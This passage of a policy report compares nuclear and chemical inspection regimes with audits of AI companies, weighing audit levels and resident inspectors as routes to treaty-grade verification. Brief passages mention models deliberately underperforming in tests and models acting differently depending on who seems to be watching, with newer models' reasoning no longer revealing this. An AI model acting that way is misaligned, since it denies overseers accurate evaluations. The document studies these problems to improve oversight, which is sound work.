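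The other group tried to find out what the rest of Tuwaitha had been used for, but learned almost nothing. Somebody had stripped the buildings, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of the work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose but could not tell what had used the power.

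Foreign governments supplied the missing lead. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left. Other information pointed to an enrichment program using calutrons, machines that separate uranium with powerful magnets. Americans who had worked with calutrons on the wartime bomb project studied the team's own pictures of Tarmiya.

The second team searched for the discs. Guards at a military camp turned it away, and when Iraq let it in three days later, the equipment was gone. The team then learned of a new location and arrived without warning. Guards again refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

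On July 7, under threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Much of the equipment was buried in the desert. In September, again acting on intelligence, inspectors seized documents about weapons design from two buildings in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a parking lot for days.

Iraq had also cheated inside the part of its program that the IAEA inspected. Regular visits to one safeguarded facility had not stopped its operators from using it for undeclared work between inspections. France told the agency's Board that Iraq had irradiated 46 uranium-filled pins there and obtained 3 grams of plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). A bomb takes kilograms, and Iraq called the amount insignificant. Germany's delegate replied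 that the agency might well have exempted such a small quantity if Iraq had reported it.

The Board's members drew different lessons. Canada's delegate said that the safeguards rules were not to blame, because Iraq had set out to get around them. The IAEA later came closer to blaming the system. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who led the agency's Iraq office, says the whole international community was mistaken to assume that states would keep their promises and to check only what they declared. Both views can be right, since Iraq cheated and a system built on declarations had little chance of detecting it.

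### What the IAEA changed

In 1997 the Board approved a model protocol, known as the Additional Protocol, that addressed several of the gaps Iraq had used. Besides declaring nuclear material, states that accept it must describe every building on a nuclear site and report uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make listed equipment such as centrifuge parts. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to account for the other three quarters of Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have tested any false entry.

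Inspectors also gained a new kind of visit, called complementary access. They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice to check that nothing undeclared is there. If they are already on the site for another inspection, two hours' notice is normally enough. This is much faster than a CWC challenge inspection, and no state has to accuse another. The right is narrower outside the places a state has declared. There, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at a location it names, and a state that cannot grant access must try to meet the agency's needs at a nearby location or by other means.

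Environmental sampling means wiping a surface with a cloth and analyzing the particles it picks up. Uranium work leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, so a sample can show that an operator's declaration is false even when the paperwork is perfect. Baute ranks the technique among the most effective in nuclear verification. Computing leaves no comparable particles, so the search for hidden AI chips has to rely on other traces.

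The agency also began to combine its own findings with satellite images, trade data, published research and information from governments, and to draw a conclusion about the state as a whole. For example, an analyst may ask why a country with no declared enrichment plant is buying parts for one.

Baute argues that with these powers the agency would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible because inspectors already visited the site. The argument is weaker for Tarmiya, which was not a declared nuclear site, so inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there.

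Iraq also provides the best evidence that a search for undeclared activity can succeed. After 1991 the Security Council let the IAEA go anywhere in the country, and the agency uncovered most of the program before a senior official defected in 1995 and Iraq handed over many more documents. Inspections stopped at the end of 1998. Baute writes that for the next four years, satellite images and defectors' stories could not establish whether the program had restarted. Inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 7, 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revival and asked for more time to finish. The American-led search after the invasion did not contradict the IAEA's findings.

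But few states will accept such conditions unless they have just lost a war. In 1991 Canada's delegate warned that the authority behind the inspections came from Iraq's defeat and might not exist in the next case.

The work also required skills other than accounting. South Africa invited the IAEA in after secretly dismantling its bombs. According to Kelley, the agency's material accountants could verify the uranium, but the agency lacked the in-house expertise to verify what had happened to the weapons. One of his six lessons is that inspectors need broad industrial experience.

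### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Inspectors can use the wider powers only while a state allows it, and Iran has withdrawn its permission in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Since then, the IAEA has had no complementary access anywhere in the country and cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activity, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors could still visit declared facilities for four years after Iran stopped applying the protocol.

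On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In November, IAEA (2025) reported to the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities under an agreement reached in Cairo in September. The day after that report, Iran announced that the agreement was over.

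Further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted inspections again. Inspectors gained access to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June but to no site in the following months, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). In November the agency's director general told the Board that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the last quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

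The most worrying gap is in material that Iran had declared. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. They no longer know how much there is or where it is. The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge, because inspectors no longer have the unbroken chain of counts, seals and camera records they need to rely on an earlier figure. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images gave the agency a reason to ask for a visit, which Iran did not grant.

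Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Once inspectors lose access, they may know little more about a declared plant than about an undeclared one.

Iran's ambassador says the attacks have made safe access "materially impossible", and its president has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic deal. Western governments answer that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's safety argument is stronger for the bombed plants than for the ten facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 attacks did not hit. The agency could not enter those ten either in the months before its June 2026 report.

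On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against and can veto any action there, so a response is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Canada's delegate had this kind of situation in mind in 1991. Good records at an Iranian plant make no difference while the government keeps the inspectors out.

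### What treaties have provided for

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to compare who inspects. In two-party treaties, the states inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an institution such as the OPCW or the IAEA inspects in 47.4% of them. Large groups of states would struggle to organize hundreds of mutual inspections, and an accused government finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political.

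A companion analysis by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that institutions carry out only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that involve a challenge. By those figures, roughly four in ten institutional mechanisms include a challenge, compared with about one in twenty of those in which states inspect each other.

These numbers describe what treaties provide for, so a right that nobody has used counts as much as one used daily. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and they give different totals for the agreements in the database (33 and 31). The broad pattern is clear enough to rely on despite these limits, but small differences in the percentages mean little.

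Inspection between two rivals can be very intrusive at a single site. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means, such as surveillance satellites, are also in two-party treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. Protecting satellite surveillance of data centers in a treaty with many members would therefore be new.

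Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty built around such monitoring, with a network that tracks electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and visits to follow up anything odd. They also see difficulties that chemical inspectors do not face. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding them does not show what they are used for. Hiring may also be hard, because inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 or more.

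States have not used challenge inspections, so one proposal is to trigger an inspection automatically when the monitoring network detects unusual computing activity. No state would have to accuse another, which would remove the accuser's political risk. The treaty would have to set the threshold carefully, since an honest company's power use can also jump when it opens a new data hall. Inspectors would still need the host state to let them in.

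## The view that audit experience prepares firms for inspection

Suppose the imaginary AI treaty limits a routine inspection to 96 hours, as the CWC does at a Schedule 2 plant. A company that needs two days to find its chip records would use up half the visit. An audited company might find them in an hour, because it gathers evidence for outsiders every year. On this view, inspectors and auditors need much the same help, so a company that already helps auditors is better prepared for inspectors.

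Few writers make the full argument that audit experience prepares firms for treaty inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to private companies that check their customers, and Choussat and Khoja point to the monitoring that AI companies already do. Neither claims that a SOC 2 audit prepares a firm for a treaty inspection. The view resembles an older claim that drug-factory inspections would satisfy a biological weapons treaty.

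Good records also protect an honest company from suspicion. Say the imaginary company started the year with 28,000 chips and received 3,000 more, but the inspector counts only 30,000. If the company can show that it returned 800 failed chips to the manufacturer and scrapped 200, the figures balance. Without those records, it looks the same as a company that has moved 1,000 chips to a secret warehouse. The inspector would have to leave the discrepancy unresolved, and a rival government might take that as a sign of cheating.

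### Six routines, and what would have to change

An auditor uses a company's records to test its controls, while an inspector would use them to check quantities and activities. Inspectors would want purchase and disposal records to check the chip count, as well as power bills and job logs that show what ran on the chips and when. The right to copy these records would be the hard part, because an auditor keeps evidence under a contract with the company, but an inspector who takes job logs home is carrying commercial secrets to another government. A treaty might let inspectors read the logs only on site, or have them leave copies there under seal. The company might also have to keep its logs for several years, since inspectors may want to check old figures, as they do at chemical plants.

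Door and login records would help the inspector work out who was where. If forty people enter the building each morning but only thirty ever enter the three declared halls, he will ask where the other ten go. The company helps choose the dates of an audit, but it might get only days or hours of notice before an inspection. It would need to export its logs quickly and stop any routine deletion as soon as notice arrived. Employees might also object to a foreign government having their names.

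Staff at a data center that receives auditors know how to sign visitors in and escort them. A good escort saves an inspector time by opening cabinets and finding the engineer who knows where a cable goes. But a US company may never have let a Chinese official near its chips, and a treaty would have to override any company policy or export rule that kept the official out. The official might also need an interpreter. The company would probably have to accept a government Host Team, as the Ohio chemical plant does, and so would not run the visit alone.

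Companies have learned from confidentiality agreements with auditors which documents are sensitive and how to show part of a file. This helps inspectors, because a company that can black out a customer's name can release the rest of the job log. But a contract offers little protection against a foreign state. A company can sue an accounting firm that leaks a secret, but it would probably have to ask its own government to complain about an inspector. It would also have to rewrite its customer contracts to allow inspections, for which the EU's rules on banks' cloud contracts offer a model.

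Companies are also used to follow-up questions. When an inspector asks about unexplained power use, a company with audit experience is more likely to answer with maintenance records for a faulty cooling system than with a vague assurance. The right to refuse requests would change the most under treaty inspection. A company that turns down an auditor's request may have to explain to its customers why it received a poor report or none at all. Under rules like the CWC's managed access, the host state would have to answer for whatever the company withheld, so a refusal could become a dispute between governments.

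A compliance team that collects evidence and prepares engineers for audit interviews would also give a treaty inspector one office to call. However, someone who can explain door permissions may not know why a job used 8,000 chips for nine days, so research engineers would have to join the team. Compliance staff also learn to keep visitors within the agreed scope, which is proper in an audit but would be obstruction if an inspector had a right to see a hall outside that scope.

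The records and staff would carry over most easily from audits to inspections, because a company can improve both with money and practice. The rules on copying, nationality and refusal are matters of law, which a company could not settle by itself however many audits it went through.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, and could question employees and read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and data on computing use. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see, without the power to operate anything.

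An inspector might start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether each one is research into making AI more capable. To stop AI systems from designing their successors without human control, the rules might limit how long AI agents can work on their own and forbid them to start training runs. Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. They would look at which skills the training data targets and measure how much the model improves.

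Many skeptics think such an agreement must wait for new technology that shows what a chip is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. A government might defeat today's versions by extracting their secret keys or using a laser to alter data on the chip. Choussat and Khoja answer that an agreement needs this technology only if the two sides insist on keeping secrets from the inspectors. Otherwise, people can read the logs. Companies already save records of experiments and computing jobs, and most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the proposal. Giving inspectors access might require little more than new read-only accounts. AI agents could search the records for possible violations and pass them to a person.

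This argument is persuasive for a company that inspectors can enter. A company that cheated would have to keep the messages of hundreds of people consistent with its code and computing records every day, with an inspector present. The proposal allows inspectors to search with the company's own AI agents, but outside agents would be safer because the company could tamper with its own.

Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But an inspector can count warheads without deciding what they are for. An inspector enforcing limits on research would have to judge whether a set of programming exercises is meant to make a model safer or better at AI research, and the two governments could easily disagree.

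The proposal supports the idea that AI companies are ready for inspectors, but it attributes that readiness to their internal monitoring rather than to audits. A company with excellent job logs would do well under it even without a SOC 2 report, and years of clean reports would not make up for poor logs.

When Choussat and Khoja posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that classified sites would stay closed because national security agencies would not want to give up an advantage. A reply suggested tracking chips and punishing any state that refused access, as governments have done over nuclear enrichment. The proposal itself mentions export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. As Iran's case illustrates, force may slow a program but leave outsiders knowing less about it.

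### Would inspectors reveal much that rivals cannot already learn?

Whole-lab inspection would expose trade secrets to a rival country. Choussat and Khoja say this would change little, because AI companies already leak secrets. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. A foreign government could also bribe or threaten an employee, break into the network, or hide spyware in equipment before it arrives.

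There is evidence that some AI developers copy others' models. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) described distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The committee had concluded in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek very probably used this method to build its R1 model from OpenAI's models. R1's base model often identified itself as ChatGPT. OpenAI has since reported similar behavior by several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories.

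But distillation copies what a model can do without directly revealing the code, failed experiments or plans for the next model, all of which a whole-lab inspector could read. If those secrets were already easy to get, Chinese developers would have less reason to work from outputs. A spy gets fragments and may not know whether they are genuine, while an inspector would get a nearly complete and up-to-date record from the company itself. Some of the leakage that Choussat and Khoja describe is between companies, so not all of it reaches a foreign government.

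The inspectors' accounts and notes would also be a target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry about the US government's own reviews of AI models, which could concentrate sensitive details in federal systems.

The claim therefore seems right for methods that researchers have published or that many employees know, but too optimistic for unreleased work and customers' data. Supporters of the proposal could defend it better by admitting that the loss is large and arguing that slowing AI down is worth that loss.

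### Testing by the US government

American AI companies already let their government test some of their most sensitive products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early ones, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Officials from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

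Companies learn from this how to share a valuable secret with officials under controlled conditions. But the agreements, as NIST describes them, cover tests and research on models. They do not give CAISI a right to walk through data centers or search the logs for a model the developer withheld. In treaty terms, the testers can check what a company declares, but not whether the declaration is complete.

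The agreements are voluntary, and the government has already renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new policies. The Commerce Department's AI center may not be fully independent either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office.

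President Trump added another voluntary arrangement in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to participate. A later president could also revoke it, as Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order.

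The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. They would have to provide each model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the software needed to run it. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year, which the largest developers could afford. Before taking action, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and grant access.

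If the bill became law, a developer could not lawfully end the access, though Congress could repeal the law. The NSA could not block a release, and developers would not have to follow its security advice. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), notes that the bill does not say what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. The duty to give access applies only when a developer puts a model on the market, so a company that used a powerful model solely for its own research would not have to show it to anyone. That kind of use would matter a great deal under a treaty to slow AI development.

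A companion bill may be more useful for finding hidden computing. According to King & Spalding, it would require every data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report its electricity use each year, and the government would publish the figures. An inspector could then compare a data center's reported power use with its declared chips before visiting.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, is the closest American proposal to whole-lab inspection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of three current bills but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Because the evaluators would work for the US government, a company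 could get used to permanent inspectors without having admitted any foreign ones.

### Being ready and being willing

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump that includes assessments by an independent external auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since promised to hire those auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). OpenAI has gone further and asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

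These are signs that companies will accept scrutiny, but only from their own government or an auditor they hire. Even then, Trump's executive order protects companies by making the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. Whole-lab inspection would give companies much less protection against officials from a rival country.

A company's refusal might not matter much if its government wanted the treaty. When an American chemical company refuses an OPCW inspection, BIS seeks a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government with that much power over AI companies could probably make them admit inspectors.

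The government's own consent may be harder to get. In August, leading AI companies accepted the review framework that Trump had ordered, but the administration did not plan to publish it (Fortune, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The same government would have to let Chinese officials read American companies' internal messages, and China would have to give American officials the same access to Chinese companies' messages.

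Choussat and Khoja expect fear to persuade the United States and China to accept inspections. Mass unemployment, terrorism and out-of-control AI systems would threaten both countries no matter whose companies were responsible, so each government would want to see what the other was building. Both governments could change their minds after a serious enough shock. If they did, well-audited companies could probably receive inspectors sooner, but their audit records would have had little to do with the decision to allow inspections.

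## The view that audits can be strengthened step by step to treaty standard

Someone can accept that today's audits would miss the fourth hall and still think audits are the right place to start. On this view, governments and companies should keep giving auditors more time, access and independence until an audit is good enough for a treaty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that run from a short test of one AI system to what they call treaty-grade verification, meaning that the result holds up even if the company cheats whenever it can.

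Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in the same month to campaign for outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for organizations that already test AI models, so they stand to benefit if the field grows.

The scale is meant for developers of leading AI models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might offer its best-behaved model for testing while its own staff use another with fewer safeguards. A SOC 2 report that covers only three of four halls can mislead in the same way.

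### The four levels

Suppose the imaginary company also develops AI models, and is using the fourth hall to train one that it has told nobody about.

A level 1 audit looks at one AI system and usually takes a few weeks. A single organization or small team tests several versions through the developer's online interface, with and without the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditors also read some internal documents, interview key staff and collect written statements from management. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, such as writing code for cyberattacks, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But they take most of what the company tells them at face value. They cannot detect deliberate concealment, and they would learn nothing about the fourth hall.

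A level 2 audit takes months. Accredited auditors, helped by specialists, see part of the model's inner workings, samples of its training logs and records of how the company divides up its computing power. They also read the full safety case, the company's structured argument that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They interview people in several departments to learn whether staff follow the written policies. The auditors must avoid depending on one client for their income and must wait before moving between the audit firm and the company.

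Level 2 auditors can catch sloppy work, or a company that reports only its most flattering test results. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company has left the fourth hall out of its computing records, the auditors will not find the hidden model. Brundage and colleagues equate this level with reasonable assurance, the standard that SOC 2 auditors already apply to a narrower subject. They acknowledge that some other fields would not count a level 1 engagement as an audit.

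At level 3, the auditors stop relying on the company's honesty. Several accredited firms stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They have full access to the models and training data, and can read internal messages about safety and security as staff write them. Automated monitoring looks for unreported training, and an oversight body receives the uncensored reports. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audits.

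Level 3 auditors can find a large hidden training run if the compute accounting is good enough. In the example, they might notice that the company had bought more chips than three halls hold. They could still miss the run if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment, several parties colluded, or someone altered the chips before delivery. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would not rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

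Level 4 auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them, and they check continuously. Several independently selected teams work without relying on the same tools or people. The company's logs reveal any tampering, its chips supply signed evidence of how they are configured, and the auditors destroy a few chips to check for modifications. They also inspect buildings without warning and pay whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power. Other specialists test the checks by trying to defeat them.

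Governments would probably have to take part at this level, to provide enforcement and access to national security information. The auditors might come from several countries and need security clearances. They should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but could miss an evasion method that nobody had thought of or one that used an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

### Cost and readiness

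Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
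| 4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The $5 million figure for level 4 looks low. It would pay for about ten senior AI engineers at $500,000 a year each, and level 4 needs several teams as well as chip-testing equipment. But the largest developers could afford many times that amount, and cost is probably not the main obstacle.

The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on significant investment starting soon. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues described level 4 as infeasible at the time and level 3 as very difficult at best. Auditors at those levels need to know that they have seen everything that matters, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An employee can switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, and either act could have serious consequences and leave little trace.

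Auditors are also scarce. In January the organizations that specialize in testing leading AI models together had only a few hundred full-time staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). At level 4, a single developer would need several such teams.

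Even the basic tests are getting harder to trust. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt. Level 1 auditors get much of their evidence from such tests, so they may need better methods just to stay as confident as they are now.

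### What had happened by December 2026

Developers had bought or accepted some level 1 audits before the scale existed. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, examining the company's methods, test results and safeguards. It also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

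Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any audit has since reached level 2, because developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* described safety claims about AI as still resting entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. If that is right, no audit yet had the independence that level 3 requires.

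Developers have tried some of the tools for the higher levels. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a way to evaluate a model inside a sealed-off part of a chip, so that the evaluator does not see the model's inner workings and the company does not see the test questions. They used only small systems that were not in commercial use. AVERI planned its own audit pilots, which Brundage described in *The Launch of AVERI* as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

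Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the boldest offer. On September 12, he called for AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to confirm that they had. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact secrets, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavorable. This would come close to level 3 access, though Anthropic would be granting it voluntarily.

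Chiodo thinks that reserving the right to redact is enough to defeat the purpose. He also expects evaluators who work inside the company to make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues are more favorable to auditors who work inside a company, and point out that US regulators place inspectors inside nuclear power plants and the biggest financial institutions. But those inspectors work for a regulator that can punish the company.

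The September accord with President Trump has done more to spread outside audits than to strengthen them. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI audits, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise either by hiring a small team for three weeks or by paying for a full level 2 audit.

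The timetable is also odd. Stan reports that the companies have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor hired on time may have no finished standards to test against until the company writes its own.

Ordinary compliance audits are also getting stronger. The AICPA and AIUC, an AI insurance company, now offer a SOC 2 examination combined with a certificate for AI agents, which testers recheck every quarter. This makes a report less likely to go out of date, but the client still decides which systems to submit.

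### Does level 1 lead to level 4?

Some of what people learn at the lower levels would be useful at the highest level. A company that has been through level 2 has sorted its computing records into a form that outsiders can follow. Its auditors have learned which documents to ask for and how to handle a model safely. Both sides may have agreed on tests, secure rooms and rules for redaction. A future AI inspectorate could recruit people who have spent years auditing developers, and so avoid the shortage of expertise that the IAEA faced in South Africa.

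The terms of the audit change less gradually. A company accepts a level 1 audit partly because it can choose the auditor, negotiate the scope and refuse the next audit. At level 3, it loses control over scope and payment, and level 4 adds surprise visits by teams that somebody else has selected. The company could complete ten level 1 audits without agreeing to any of these terms, and its good experience might depend on not having had to.

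A contract could bring audits part of the way to treaty standard. The company could agree in advance to surprise visits, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That discourages refusal, but the company can still refuse without offering the kind of substitute that managed access requires. A company can also let a contract expire when it has something to hide, which is why level 4 would need governments and probably new laws.

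It is also unclear who would push companies up the scale. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and government buyers will create the kind of pressure for AI audits that made SOC 2 reports common. A bank buying an AI model might want level 2, but it has little reason to pay for protection against an elaborate conspiracy by its supplier. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize selling products, so customers have less influence over them. Under a treaty, the most worrying developer would be one that stayed at the bottom of the scale or never took part.

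The European Union has given itself oversight powers by law, without waiting for private audits to mature. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. None of this depends on a developer having done well at level 1. However, Lena argues that the Commission still enforces definitions of safety that the companies partly set, so legal access has not made up for the lack of good standards.

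Choussat and Khoja would skip the scale. Their whole-lab inspectors would start with roughly level 3 access and rely on existing logs. Brundage and colleagues also believe that human methods, such as careful vetting of auditors, could support level 3 now, but they want tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips themselves before calling an audit treaty-grade. The two groups disagree largely about how much deception to plan for. If a company could not keep up a lie in front of resident inspectors, there would be less reason to wait for level 4.

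### The argument from early norms

Supporters of gradual strengthening can reply that level 1 matters even if nobody learns from it how to run level 4. Brundage and colleagues describe early habits of access and disclosure as "soft law", which shapes what formal oversight can realistically require later. Once METR has read an unredacted document at one company, it is harder for another company to justify refusing outsiders the same access. A government drafting a treaty could then start from something companies already do.

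The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some support for this view. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Signatories must have outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, so a practice that a few developers began voluntarily has become a recognized route to legal compliance. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

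In other industries, audits and inspections did become stronger over time, but several of the biggest steps came from legislators reacting to a disaster. The US Congress tightened the rules for drugs after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it created a regulator for company auditors after the collapse of Enron, an energy firm that also paid its auditor large consulting fees. American aviation leaders, by contrast, supported the first federal safety law in 1926 because they thought flying would not succeed commercially without it.

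Early norms can also weaken later oversight. Companies that get used to choosing their auditors and redacting reports may treat any stricter rule as a break with accepted practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Desai makes the related point that customers may mistake a favorable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

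How auditors are paid is a good test of the step-by-step view, because Brundage and colleagues set a deadline for progress on it. By the end of 2026, before the field grew much larger, they wanted progress toward funding audits without making auditors depend on the companies they audit. They suggested payments by insurers or an industry levy, without choosing between them. The White House accord instead has each company hire its own auditor by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse to handle funding and accreditation. For now, though, the largest expansion of AI auditing is establishing a system of company-hired auditors, which level 3 would have to abolish.

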